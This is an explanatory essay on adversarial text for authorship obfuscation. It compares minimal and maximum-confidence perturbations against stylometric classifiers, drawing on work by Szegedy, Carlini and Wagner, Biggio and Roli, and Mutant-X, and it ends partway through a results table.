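# Minimal and strong perturbation in adversarial text: how much a protective rewrite should change

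## Adversarial text as protection for an anonymous writer

An adversarial text is one that someone has altered so that a classifier misclassifies it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as spam or legitimate mail, and spammers were altering their messages to get past such programs more than twenty years ago. The same technique can protect privacy. Software can often infer who wrote an unsigned document by measuring its style, which is called stylometry. A writer who wants to stay anonymous can rewrite the document so that the software attributes it to somebody else. Researchers call this authorship obfuscation if the rewrite preserves the meaning of the text.

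How much the writer has to change is not fully settled. Much of the research on adversarial examples, in both images and text, looks for the smallest alteration that works. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, a survey of some two decades of work on obfuscation, suggests that a larger reorganisation of wording and sentences may protect better. Wang follows Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, in calling the aim of minimal alteration a misconception.

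### Classifiers and decision boundaries

Spam filters show the mechanism in its simplest form. A linear filter turns a message into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each of them the count of one word. Training on labelled mail fixes a weight w for every word, positive where the word is typical of spam and negative where it is typical of ordinary mail. The filter then computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

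where b is a constant, and treats any message with a score above zero as spam. The points at which the score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. Spammers, as Biggio and Roli recount, misspelt the words that gave them away and padded their messages with innocent ones. Each misspelling takes a positive term out of the sum and each innocent word puts a negative one in, so the message drifts towards the boundary and eventually crosses it. By 2004 researchers had shown that a few well-chosen changes of this kind could defeat a linear filter and leave the message readable. A classifier with many categories works in much the same way, except that it computes one score per category and the highest wins. The boundary between two categories then lies where their scores tie.

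A perturbation is the difference between the original text and the altered version. A minimal perturbation is the smallest change that makes a given classifier err, so it leaves the text just past the classifier's decision boundary. A strong perturbation is larger, because the writer wants to move the text well past the boundary or change more of its style.

An adversarial example doesn't have to involve a small change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an adversary can change, "often with only minimal perturbation", so small changes are common but not required. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) starts from a definition with no size limit (an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err) and observes that later work frequently narrowed the term to restricted, often small,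 changes. The narrower meaning suits images, where the aim is usually for viewers to notice nothing, but it suits anonymous posts less well because their readers never see the original.

### The reversal of roles

In the spam case, the attacker alters the text and the defender is the mail provider who runs the classifier. Anonymous writing reverses these roles. *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) describes the reversed arrangement for a family of privacy threats, from guessing people's politics from the pages they like on Facebook to naming the author of an unsigned document. The attacker uses a classifier to guess something private about a person from public data, and the defender adds noise to that data until the classifier gets the private fact wrong. For an anonymous writer, the public data is the text and the private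 fact is the writer's name. From here on, "attacker" means the party trying to identify the writer, even though the writer produces the adversarial example.

The same notation describes a spammer evading a filter and a writer hiding their identity, but their positions differ a good deal. Wang writes the altered text as x′ = x + δx, where δx is the perturbation, and the writer succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y, where f is the attacker's classifier and y the true author. A spammer whose first message fails can send a second, whereas a whistle-blower typically publishes once, does not know which classifier the attacker has (or whether there is one), and does not find out whether the rewrite worked. The attacker can also analyze the same text again years later with better software.

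Jia and Gong deal with the unknown classifier by having the defender train a surrogate model and craft the noise against it. They rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation that defeats one model to defeat others. In their test, the public data were people's ratings of mobile apps, and the private fact was the city they lived in. Altering at most four ratings per person on average cut the accuracy of several attacks by 75%. This result is encouraging, but a defender can change a rating freely, whereas a writer who wants to raise the frequency of "of" has to write sentences in which the word belongs. NIST names the same two obstacles for text in general. Words are discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly, and the altered version has to preserve the meaning.

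### What the attacker measures

Authorship analysis has two main forms. In attribution, the attacker chooses the author from a set of candidates. In verification, the attacker decides whether two texts have the same author, which is more useful when the real author may not be among the known candidates. An anonymous writer escapes attribution if another candidate scores higher, but verification involves no other candidates, so the text has to look unlike the writer's own earlier work.

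Both forms depend on habits that stay fairly steady from one document to the next. *Sui Generis* (2024), a study of authorship in Latin texts, lists the classic ones: frequencies of words and punctuation marks, sentence lengths, sequences of characters, and frequencies of parts of speech. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "that", are the best known. Grammar requires them and they carry little content, so their rates depend less on the topic than the rates of nouns do. Character sequences are runs of adjacent letters, such as "nsid" in "inside", and they capture word endings, spelling habits and fragments of common phrases.

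A single stylistic feature can be weak evidence of who wrote a text. In 2013 Patrick Juola compared *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith, with books by J. K. Rowling and three established crime novelists. In Language Log's *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, Juola reported cutting the novel into 11 sections. By word length, six sections were closest to Rowling and five to P. D. James. By the 100 most common words, four were closest to Rowling and four to Val McDermid, and the other three were split between James and Ruth Rendell. Rowling later confirmed that she wrote the book. A rewrite meant to hide the author may disrupt one of these measures but leave another unchanged.

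Combined features do much better. Wang cites a model with several hundred hand-made features that picked the right author out of 50 more than 90% of the time, and another that was right about 25% of the time among 100,000 candidates, compared with 0.001% for guessing. Such methods traditionally need several thousand words of known writing from each candidate and several hundred words of the disputed text, but some writers can now be identified without these samples. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave current language models a single text at a time, with no list of candidates or samples of their writing. The best model named the reviewer behind 55% of some 15,000 unpublished reviews for a machine-learning conference. Its success depended heavily on how much of the person's writing was probably in its training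 data.

### A round trip through German

Wang works through a small example that starts from a real lawsuit. An anonymous reviewer on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, criticised the games company Machine Zone. The company sued the reviewer as "John Doe" and demanded that Glassdoor reveal the reviewer's identity. A trial court ordered Glassdoor to comply, but an appellate court reversed the order. Wang asks what might have happened if the company had turned to stylometry, since it would have had plenty of its employees' emails and reports to analyse.

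Wang used 17 authors from a research corpus as the suspects, each with roughly 6,500 words of writing, and held back one sample by one of them to serve as the anonymous post. The attacker's classifier was a linear support vector machine, which is trained to leave the widest possible gap between categories. It used only the frequencies of function words, rescaled so that very common words would not dominate. It ranked the true author first, with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 1/17, or about 0.06, for a random guess. Wang then used translation software to translate the sample into German and back into English, a method called back-translation. When given this version, the same classifier ranked the true author third.

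Surprisingly little had changed. Wang prints both versions, and by a hand count about 26 of the 180 words in the new one are new or moved, roughly one in seven. Many of them are function words. "That" occurs once in the original and three times in the new version, and "due to it being" has become "because it was". The software also replaced "graph" with "chart" and "figures" with "numbers", but those substitutions cannot have affected a classifier that counts only function words. Whether the edits change something the attacker measures therefore matters at least as much as the size of the perturbation.

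The reverse can apparently happen too. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, show a blog post that one paraphrasing method shrank to a single sentence, after which their classifier still named the author. (The example is a little shaky, because they print the same surviving sentence for a second method and mark that one as unidentified.)

Wang's case illustrates the idea but is weak evidence, because it tests one text against one simple classifier, which gave the true author a probability of only 0.18 to begin with. Third place among 17 is also poor protection if the company is willing to question three people. The translation also changed the meaning slightly, although Wang treats the versions as equivalent. It replaced "one of a kind" with the non-word "asing", and it says Google holds the majority of the market "via" its competitors instead of "over" them. A careful writer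 would fix such errors by hand, and might restore some of the old style in doing so.

### Three levels of change

Wang distinguishes disrupting single words from reorganising diction and sentences. The survey illustrates the distinction with equivalent sentences from an earlier book on style, starting from "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her."

At the level of single words, a writer could replace "suitable" with "appropriate", which also changes "a" to "an". At the level of diction and phrasing, "at a loss" could become "unable". At the level of sentence structure, the writer could rewrite the whole sentence as "No one fitting could be found to tend her needs." This version omits the people who were searching, makes the verb passive, and replaces the noun "attendant" with the verb "tend". Linguists use finer categories. *Semantically-informed distance and similarity measures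 for paraphrase plagiarism identification* (2018), for example, uses a typology with separate classes for word endings, vocabulary, discourse and meaning, but three levels are enough to describe what a rewriter does.

Each level of change affects different features. Swapping one adjective for another changes some character sequences but not the sentence length, and it barely affects the function words. The rebuilt sentence keeps only two of the original's eight function words, "to" and "her". Structural change is probably often the stronger defence, but it can leave the vocabulary unchanged. "When the office closed, we went home" and "We went home when the office closed" have different structures but the same words, so a classifier that counts function words would give them the same score.

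### Measuring size and meaning

A writer comparing possible rewrites needs to measure how much each one changes the original and check that it still means the same. The simplest measure of change is the share of words replaced. This measure doesn't account for word order, and it counts replacing "graph" with "chart" the same as replacing "which" with "that".

PINC, short for Paraphrase In N-gram Changes, extends the count to sequences of words. Chen and Dolan (2011), in *Collecting Highly Parallel Data for Paraphrase Evaluation*, defined it for a source sentence s and a candidate rewrite c as

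PINC(s, c) = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |Gₙ(s) ∩ Gₙ(c)| / |Gₙ(c)|), summed over n = 1 to N,

where Gₙ stands for the sequences of n neighbouring words in a sentence. In plain terms, one finds the share of the rewrite's single words that are absent from the source, does the same for its word pairs, and so on up to length N, and averages the shares. Take N = 2 and the sentence about the attendant. The version "We were unable to find an appropriate attendant for her" has ten words, of which "unable", "an" and "appropriate" are new, and nine pairs, of which five are new. The average of 3/10 and 5/9 is about 0.43. In "No one fitting could be found to tend her needs", eight of ten words and all nine pairs are new, which gives 0.90.

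| Rewrite | New words | New pairs | PINC (N = 2) | METEOR (exact matches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We were unable to find an appropriate attendant for her | 3 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| No one fitting could be found to tend her needs | 8 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

PINC scores depend on N, so they are comparable only when N is the same. At N = 4, the setting Chen and Dolan used, the same two sentences score about 0.68 and 0.95.

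Leaving words out does not raise a rewrite's PINC score. Several of the changes in Wang's sample were omissions, such as a dropped "previously" and a dropped "again", and an omission can remove a habit as well as a substitution can. PINC also does badly when a writer reorders a sentence. Patil, Singh and Joshi (2022), in *Understanding Metrics for Paraphrasing*, found that it failed as a measure of difference for reversed paraphrases, in which the end of a sentence moves towards the front. In the office sentence, none of the seven words is new and only one of the six word pairs is ("home when"), so PINC is 0.08 even though the clauses have changed places. PINC also doesn't check meaning. A string of random words would score close to 1, which is why Chen and Dolan paired it with a separate measure of whether the sense had survived.

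METEOR is one candidate for that second job. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed it to grade machine translations against a human one, and for a rewrite the original text takes the place of the human translation. The program pairs up words that are identical, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. If P is the share of the rewrite's words that found a partner and R the share of the original's, the score is

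METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³),

where a chunk is an unbroken run of partnered words in the same order in both texts. The first factor puts most of the weight on R, that is, on covering the original. The second lowers the score of a rewrite whose matches lie scattered.

With exact matches only, the "unable" version has seven matched words in three chunks and scores about 0.57. The synonym stage might raise that score if its thesaurus pairs "suitable" with "appropriate". The "no one fitting" version has two matched words in two chunks and scores about 0.08. Yet any reader would say both sentences mean the same as the original. METEOR here still largely measures overlap, so a writer who insisted on a high score would rule out strong perturbation before trying it. Even on the translations for which Banerjee and Lavie built it, its correlation with human judgements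 of single sentences was only about 0.33 for Chinese and 0.35 for Arabic, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Embedding similarity avoids some of this. A neural network converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors even if they share no words. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Khan and colleagues point out that the cosine can stay high when a rewrite has lost rare words such as names and technical terms, which are often the point of the message. A whistle-blower's report that no longer names the product at fault might still pass the test. The score also depends on the network that produced the vectors, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. Khan and colleagues averaged over three networks.

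John Doe could have computed all of these numbers before posting the review, but could not have used them to predict what the company's classifier would do with it. They compare the rewrite with the original, while the classifier compares the rewrite with everything else Doe has written. How much should such a writer change, and how could the writer know that it is enough?

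## The goal: the smallest change or a safe margin

How much a writer should change a text depends on the goal, and researchers have mostly worked with two. One is to find a minimal perturbation, the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. This is enough if the writer knows the attacker's classifier exactly. The other is to make the classifier as decisively wrong as possible with a limited amount of change, which leaves a margin in case the classifier differs from the one the writer expected.

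### Two objectives

Let x be the original text, x′ the altered version and d(x, x′) the distance between them under some measure of size, such as the number of words replaced. A minimal perturbation solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x),

where label(x) is the author whom the classifier names for the original, presumably the right one. A clear error counts for no more here than a narrow one.

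The other objective, which Biggio and Roli favour, fixes the size in advance:

maximise Ω(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, where

Ω(x′) = highest score of any wrong author − score of the true author.

The limit d_max is the perturbation budget, and the solution is a maximum-confidence perturbation. Ω is negative when the classifier predicts the true author, zero on the boundary, and positive when another author scores higher. A minimal perturbation stops as soon as Ω passes zero, whereas a maximum-confidence perturbation continues until the budget is used up or no further change can raise Ω.

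The smallest change that works may be more than the writer will accept, while the best change within a budget may not be enough to cross the boundary. The writer also has to choose that budget, d_max. Wang suggests that a whistle-blower might put anonymity ahead of grammar and meaning when only one or two people had access to the inside information, which would mean accepting a very large d_max.

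Maximising Ω can raise the score of one particular wrong author, so the classifier may confidently attribute the text to an innocent colleague. This side effect matters more in authorship attribution than in image classification. Wang calls doing it deliberately "framing". A writer could try to avoid it by lowering their own score without raising anyone else's very far. Verification doesn't compare candidate authors, so the goal there is to push the same-author score as far below the threshold as the budget allows.

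### An invented example

Suppose that the attacker's classifier uses only two measurements of a text, a and b, which might be rescaled rates of two function words. It computes

s = 3a + 4b − 10

and identifies the writer if s is positive. The writer's draft has a = 2 and b = 3.5, so it scores 6 + 14 − 10 = 10.

The score falls fastest if the writer lowers a and b in the ratio 3 to 4, the ratio of their weights. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length 2 and ends at (0.8, 1.9), where the score is 0 and any further step in that direction would make the classifier err. A change of length 3 in the same direction ends at (0.2, 1.1), where the score is −5.

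Now suppose that the attacker actually uses a different model, 4a + 3b − 8, which the writer has never seen.

| Version | Length of change | Score on the known model | Score on the unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3.5), the draft | 0 | 10 | 10.5 |
| (0.8, 1.9) | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| (0.2, 1.1) | 3 | −5 | −3.9 |
| (4.4, 1.7) | 3 | 10 | 14.7 |

The unseen model still identifies the text after the smallest change, but not after the larger one. The change in the last row has length 3, but its direction is useless. It lowers b and raises a, which leaves the known model's score at 10 and makes the text easier for the unseen model to identify.

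For a linear classifier like this one, both objectives move the text in the same direction and differ only in how far they move it. With a budget of 3, the maximum-confidence solution is the version at (0.2, 1.1). With a budget of 1, the best available score is 5, and the classifier still identifies the writer.

A length of about 2.2 in the same direction would have beaten the unseen model, so most of the third unit was unnecessary. A writer who can run only the known model can't find this out. The extra distance serves as a safety margin, and it works here because the two models have similar weights. It would not help against a third model, 4a − 3b + 5, because the draft and every other point along the writer's chosen direction score 2.5 on that model.

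### Why the smallest change became the norm

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did much to establish the search for minimal perturbations in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted to know how stable neural networks are, not to protect or attack anything. An accurate image classifier ought to tolerate tiny changes, since a tiny change to a photograph doesn't alter what it shows. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label l and looked for the smallest distortion r, measured as straight-line distance across all the pixels, that would make the network assign the label l to x + r. Finding the exact minimum is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the distortion's size and the network's error with respect to l, and then searching over the weighting.

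Szegedy and colleagues found such distortions for every image they tried, and they were hard to see. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. Biggio and Roli recount that Szegedy's team had expected substantial changes to the background or the objects. The finding mattered because the distortions were so small. A large distortion would have proved little, because anyone can change a picture until it shows something else.

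The same paper contains early evidence that minimal perturbations transfer badly. Szegedy and colleagues split a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had different layer sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. For each network, they minimally perturbed images from a separate test set so that the network misread all of them, then tested the other two networks on those images. They then enlarged the same distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1, without changing their direction, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

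| Images altered to fool | Network tested | Errors, smallest change | Errors, enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same data, other layer sizes) | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C (other data, same layer sizes) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |

All three networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered images, so some of the minimal perturbations had hardly any effect on a network other than the one they were made for. The enlarged versions worked far better, but at least half of them still failed when the two networks had different training data. An anonymous writer usually faces this situation, because the attacker has a different collection of texts.

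Szegedy and colleagues also tested random noise and found that it can make an image hard for people to read before it fools the classifier. Noise of size 0.1 caused errors on fewer than 3% of the images, barely more than with no noise. With noise of size 1, more than fifteen times as large as the minimal perturbations, a person could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

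### Asking for a margin

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the margin adjustable. Their method minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant multiple of

f(x′) = max( highest raw score of any other label − raw score of the target label, −κ ),

where the target is the wrong label they want. The term is positive while the target label trails, and it keeps falling as the target's lead grows, until the lead reaches κ. Beyond that point a larger lead brings no benefit and only the size of the change matters. Setting κ to 0 gives a minimal perturbation. Setting it to 20 gives, roughly, the smallest change that puts the target label 20 points ahead. This is a compromise between the two objectives, because it fixes the margin and minimises the size. In the invented example, a required margin of 5 leads to the change of length 3.

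Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data, made adversarial images against one, and tested them on the other. The success rate rose steadily as the margin κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, in which a network learns from an earlier network's graded probabilities instead of plain labels, success reached 100% only at κ = 40. These values of κ are in units of the first network's raw scores, so they don't show what margin another classifier would require.

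*TREND* (2020), a study of transfer between image classifiers, reports the same trade-off. Carlini and Wagner's method at κ = 0 and DeepFool, which also seeks very small changes, tended to produce low-confidence errors that were specific to one network and transferred poorly. Raising κ improved transfer but required a larger perturbation. *TREND* leaves DeepFool out of its further tests on the grounds that requiring higher confidence would defeat the method's purpose.

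The evidence from images for going beyond the minimum is therefore fairly good, provided that the extra distance is in a direction that matters to both classifiers, but it may not hold for text. An image can move 60% further in the same direction because every pixel can take intermediate values, whereas a writer can keep removing "that" only until none are left. If a in the invented example is the rate of a word, it reaches zero at a length of about 3.3, and any further change has to come from b. Going further in text soon means changing different things, which is perhaps the best reason to think of a larger rewrite as a reorganisation rather than a longer list of the same edits.

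### Testing a classifier at every size

Biggio and Roli object to how researchers test classifiers. The main misconception about these attacks, they write, is that "adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed". They trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who wanted to study sensitivity, not to test how a system would hold up against a determined opponent. An opponent who can make changes up to some limit has little reason to stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. It is more reasonable to assume that they will use the whole allowance to make the classifier as confident as possible in its error. Biggio and Roli came to the subject from spam and malware, where people try to evade detection, and they and their colleagues had already formulated the problem this way in 2013.

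Biggio and Roli recommend the security evaluation curve, which plots a classifier's accuracy against d_max, the largest change the opponent may make. Accuracy at d_max = 0 is ordinary accuracy. A classifier that is more accurate than another on unaltered inputs can lose accuracy sooner as d_max grows and end up less accurate. The curve supports statements of the form "if the change is no larger than ε, accuracy falls by no more than δ", whereas minimal perturbations, according to Biggio and Roli, support only statements about an average level of change.

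Two classifiers with the same average can perform differently once the size of the change is limited. Suppose that fooling classifier A takes a change of length 2 on each of ten texts, while fooling classifier B takes 0.5 on five of them and 3.5 on the other five. The average is 2 for both. If changes are limited to length 1, A gets all ten texts right and B gets only five. If the limit is 3, A gets none right and B still gets five.

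This part of the argument is a stronger objection to averaging than to minimal perturbations. A tester who records the smallest change for each text separately can draw the whole curve from those numbers, because a budget is enough for a text exactly when it is at least as large as that text's smallest change. The tester needs a search that finds the smallest change, but a curve based on maximum-confidence attacks depends on the quality of the search in the same way. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against defensive distillation every time, but earlier attacks had succeeded only 0.5% of the time, so a curve based on those earlier attacks would have looked almost flat.

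The case against minimal perturbations is stronger when the classifier has a defence. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with an experiment from *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) on the iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise household objects such as cups and detergent bottles. A large pre-trained network turns each image from the robot into 4,096 numbers, called deep features, and a smaller classifier uses them to identify the object as one of 28.

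Melis and colleagues added a simple defence to the smaller classifier. They used a type of classifier whose scores fall as an input gets further from the training examples, and had it reject any image if no object received a positive score. This was meant to catch images in what they call blind spots, regions of the feature space that contain almost no training examples but that an ordinary classifier still assigns to some object. A minimally perturbed image can easily end up there, since it only has to cross a boundary and need not resemble anything on the other side.

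They then altered test images with increasing budgets and plotted the robot's accuracy with and without the defence. Accuracy dropped quickly without the defence and more slowly with it. For very small changes, the defended robot's accuracy even rose slightly, probably because slightly altered images landed in blind spots and the classifier rejected them. As the budget grew, the altered images moved out of the blind spots and in among the training examples of another object. Rejection then stopped working because the smaller classifier could no longer tell them apart from real images of that object. The pictures themselves had changed much less. Biggio and Roli note that the alterations were only barely visible at distances above 150 to 200, on a scale that depends on the size of the image, and that a detergent bottle with altered features still looked nothing like a cup.

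A tester who had tried only small changes would have concluded that the defence worked. It did help somewhat, since Melis and colleagues found that an attacker needed much larger changes to fool the robot as often as before. A stricter rejection threshold improved security further but also rejected more of the genuine images.

Their measurements again show how much direction matters. Moving images a distance of 10 in random directions shifted the deep features by 0.022 on average. Moving them the same distance in directions chosen to mislead the classifier shifted the features by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far.

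### From testing classifiers to protecting writers

Some of this reasoning applies well to anonymous writing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* distinguishes changes that a person could not detect from changes that merely preserve the content, and argues that real security threats seldom require undetectable changes. In one of its examples, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match must get past copy-detection software. Viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border because they want to see the fight. An anonymous writer has similar freedom, since readers want the information, and may have even more, because the writer need not start from a finished draft. A text composed from scratch to avoid old habits has no original from which to measure d(x, x′).

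Wang discusses the misconception in a passage on irreversibility, which means that nobody can recover the original style from the altered text. Wang says that reversal depends on how complex and how large the change is, and on how much the attacker knows about the method. Minimising the change often serves to save computation and keep the text readable, but Wang calls it "tangential to the objective of effectiveness", where effectiveness means the drop in the attacker's performance. Wang adds that a larger perturbation that reorganises diction and sentences as well as disrupting single words "is potentially a more powerful defense".

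The claim that size is tangential is true by definition, because the condition for success, f(x′) ≠ y, contains no term for size. But the argument applies equally to large changes, since being large does not make a change effective either. In the invented example, the version at (4.4, 1.7) failed even though it was as large a change as the successful one.

Wang infers that reorganisation may be stronger, and signals that this is an inference with the word "potentially". Wang cites no experiment that compares small and large rewrites of the same texts. The reversal experiment Wang cites concerned methods with little randomness, and a method can be predictable whether its changes are large or small. Biggio and Roli discuss how to test a classifier by looking for the worst that could happen, and they don't discuss reversal at this point. Wang's aim is to protect a person, who gains nothing from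 a confident error as such and has to live with what the rewrite does to the message. Wang also lists irreversibility among the properties whose absence often poses no immediate threat to anonymity.

Wang's survey also includes a contrary result. Backes and colleagues found in 2016 that moving a writer's style towards its nearest stylistic neighbours protected it better than moving it towards the average of a randomly chosen group. The move towards the nearest neighbours is presumably the smaller change. This suggests that the resulting style can matter more than the size of the change, though it doesn't show that small changes are better in general.

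Transfer is probably a better argument for larger changes than reversal is. Biggio and Roli mention it in a parenthesis as a further advantage of high-confidence attacks, and the experiments on images support it. It also applies to a writer who has only a surrogate model. Wang lists transfer as a separate property of a good defence and does not connect it to the size of the change. But the argument is for a large margin on the surrogate, and a heavily reorganised text does not necessarily have one, as the reordered sentence about the closed office showed.

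### The case for a small change

Minimal perturbations remain the natural way to measure sensitivity. Biggio and Roli cite Carlini and Wagner's high-confidence attacks in support of their own view, but Carlini and Wagner used minimal perturbations for most of their evaluation. The smallest change that made a network classify a digit as another, randomly chosen digit averaged 1.76 for an ordinary network and 2.2 for one with defensive distillation. Because these figures were so close, Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence added almost nothing. They also varied the distillation temperature, the procedure's main setting, and found almost no correlation between it and the size of the smallest change.

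The same measurement can also help a writer diagnose a draft. Running the search against a surrogate shows which habits most easily identify the writer and how far the draft is from the boundary. The writer needs that distance to know how much of a rewrite is margin. In the invented example, a change of length 3 leaves a margin only because the boundary is 2 away. If the draft were twice as far from the boundary, the same change would fail.

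Small changes also protect the message. This aim is older than the research on neural networks, so the preference for small changes in text didn't come only from work on images. Biggio and Roli note that early attacks on linear spam filters altered the words with the largest weights first so that fewer words had to change. An anonymous writer has the same reason to make few edits, since each edit could blur a fact or, as in Wang's back-translated sample, introduce a word that doesn't exist. A short list of edits is also easier to check by hand than a new draft.

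A writer can keep these advantages without stopping at the boundary by choosing a margin and then searching for the smallest set of edits that achieves it on the surrogate, as Carlini and Wagner did with κ. The margin allows for modest differences between the surrogate and the attacker's classifier, and the search avoids unnecessary edits. Even a larger margin on the same habits would not protect against an attacker who measures something the surrogate ignores, like the third model in the invented example. The writer would have to change more kinds of habit.

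## Small edits: replacing words until the classifier errs

The simplest way to disguise a text is to replace a few words at a time until the available classifier attributes it to anyone but the true author. Little of the draft changes, so the meaning is easy to check. Researchers developed the best-known methods of this kind between 2006 and 2019, before language models could rewrite a page on request.

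### Fourteen changes per thousand words

In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006) tried to measure how much work it would take to disguise an author's style. They used the Federalist Papers, 85 political essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously. Hamilton and Madison both claimed 12 of them, which scholars now generally credit to Madison. Kacmarcik and Gamon imagined that Madison wanted to hide his authorship, and counted the changes that would make classifiers attribute these essays to Hamilton.

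To choose the words, they trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of tests, such as whether the rate of "upon" exceeds 0.0031. They recorded the word and threshold in the first test, removed that word from the data, and trained a new tree. Repeating this gave them a ranked list of words, each with a target frequency. Changing the top-ranked words still left half of the disputed essays attributed to Madison. Results improved when they kept only words that made up more than 0.1% of some author's words.

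The first 14 items on the shorter list (13 words and the semicolon) were enough. Essay 49, which has 3,849 words, needed 42 changes, including six more uses of "upon", nine fewer of "on" and seven more of "to". The 12 essays averaged 14.2 changes per 1,000 words. Kacmarcik and Gamon then tested five classifiers, each based on a word list from an earlier study of the essays, and all five attributed every edited essay to Hamilton.

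The researchers changed one word's frequency at a time in the table that the classifiers used as input, without rewriting any sentences, and assumed that a writer could produce a text to match. Replacing "on" with "upon" makes two of the required changes at once, but each extra "to" needs a new phrase, which adds other words too. The figure of 14.2 therefore doesn't show how many edits a readable version would need.

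Kacmarcik and Gamon aimed to push each frequency "just barely across the threshold". Fourteen such adjustments together still moved most essays well past the boundary, and the five classifiers relied on some of the same words, such as "upon". Unmasking, a verification method, was harder to defeat. It trains a classifier to tell two texts apart, removes the words it relies on most, and trains again. If one person wrote both texts, accuracy falls quickly, because only a few superficial habits separate them. The altered essays still showed this pattern when compared with Madison's other work, although less clearly than the originals. Adjusting all 35 words on the list weakened the pattern further but required 25.1 changes per 1,000 words.

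### How Mutant-X searches

*A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) introduced Mutant-X, a genetic algorithm that edits real text. It makes random changes to a group of candidate texts, keeps the best ones, and repeats. It needs to query the attacker's trained classifier, which returns a probability for the true author.

At the start of each round, the program checks whether the classifier now attributes any candidate to someone else. If so, it stops and returns that candidate. Otherwise it makes five mutants of each candidate by replacing 5% of the words, chosen at random. It never replaces proper nouns.

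The replacements come from a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Opposites often appear in similar contexts, so the five nearest neighbours of "good" include "bad". Mahmood and colleagues therefore reordered the neighbours using a list of positive and negative words, after which the top five for "good" were "astonishing", "unbelievable", "respectable", "solid" and "commendable". The program picks at random from up to five neighbours whose similarity to the original word is above 0.75.

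Next comes crossover. The program cuts some pairs of candidates at a random position and swaps their second halves, which can bring useful replacements together in one text. It then scores every candidate x against the original A:

F(x, A) = 1 / (αC(x) + (1 − α)(1 − M(x, A))),

where C is the classifier's confidence in the true author, M is the METEOR score, and α is 0.75. With these weights, lowering C by 0.1 matters three times as much as raising M by 0.1. A candidate with C = 0.5 and M = 0.9 scores 2.5, for example, and loses to one with C = 0.4 and M = 0.7, which scores about 2.67. The best five candidates go through to the next round.

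The program makes 100 independent runs of at most 25 rounds each. If several succeed, the user gets the version with the highest METEOR score.

This stopping rule accepts any error, however narrow, and the final choice favours the version closest to the original. Even so, a text can change a great deal and end up only just past the classifier's boundary. When Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) ran Mutant-X themselves in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, it altered between 71% and 79% of the sentences in a document.

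### Results against a known classifier

Mahmood and colleagues tested Mutant-X on two collections. The Extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus contains scholarly writing by 45 people recruited online, in documents of about 500 words. The Blog Authorship Corpus contains posts by 19,320 bloggers. They took groups of five and ten authors from each. One classifier was a random forest, which combined the votes of 50 decision trees and used features such as letter frequencies, function words and punctuation. The other was a neural network that took word embeddings as input.

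| Corpus | Authors | Random forest, before and after | Neural network, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan-Greenstadt | 5 | 87% → 23% | 73% → 53% |
| Brennan-Greenstadt | 10 | 69% → 10% | 59% → 25% |
| Blogs | 5 | 93% → 69% | 97% → 85% |
| Blogs | 10 | 87% → 48% | 86% → 41% |

Accuracy fell by 12 to 64 percentage points, with an average of 37. Three leading entries from an annual obfuscation competition lowered it by an average of 14 points. The largest drop comes from a small test on five Brennan-Greenstadt authors. The percentages for that test are consistent with a set of about 30 documents, so each document changes accuracy by about three points.

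Some innocent colleagues were also more likely than others to be implicated. In that five-author test, the random forest attributed the disguised texts of three authors to the same fourth author in 59% to 76% of cases.

### Recognising a narrow escape

Mahmood and colleagues then gave the texts that had fooled the random forest to other classifiers, again with five Brennan-Greenstadt authors.

| Attacker's classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
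|---|---|---|
| The random forest that Mutant-X queried | 87% | 23% |
| Support vector machine, same features | 90% | 90% |
| Random forest, other features | 77% | 63% |
| Support vector machine, other features | 63% | 73% |
| Neural network | 73% | 77% |
| Vote among six classifiers | 93% | 90% |

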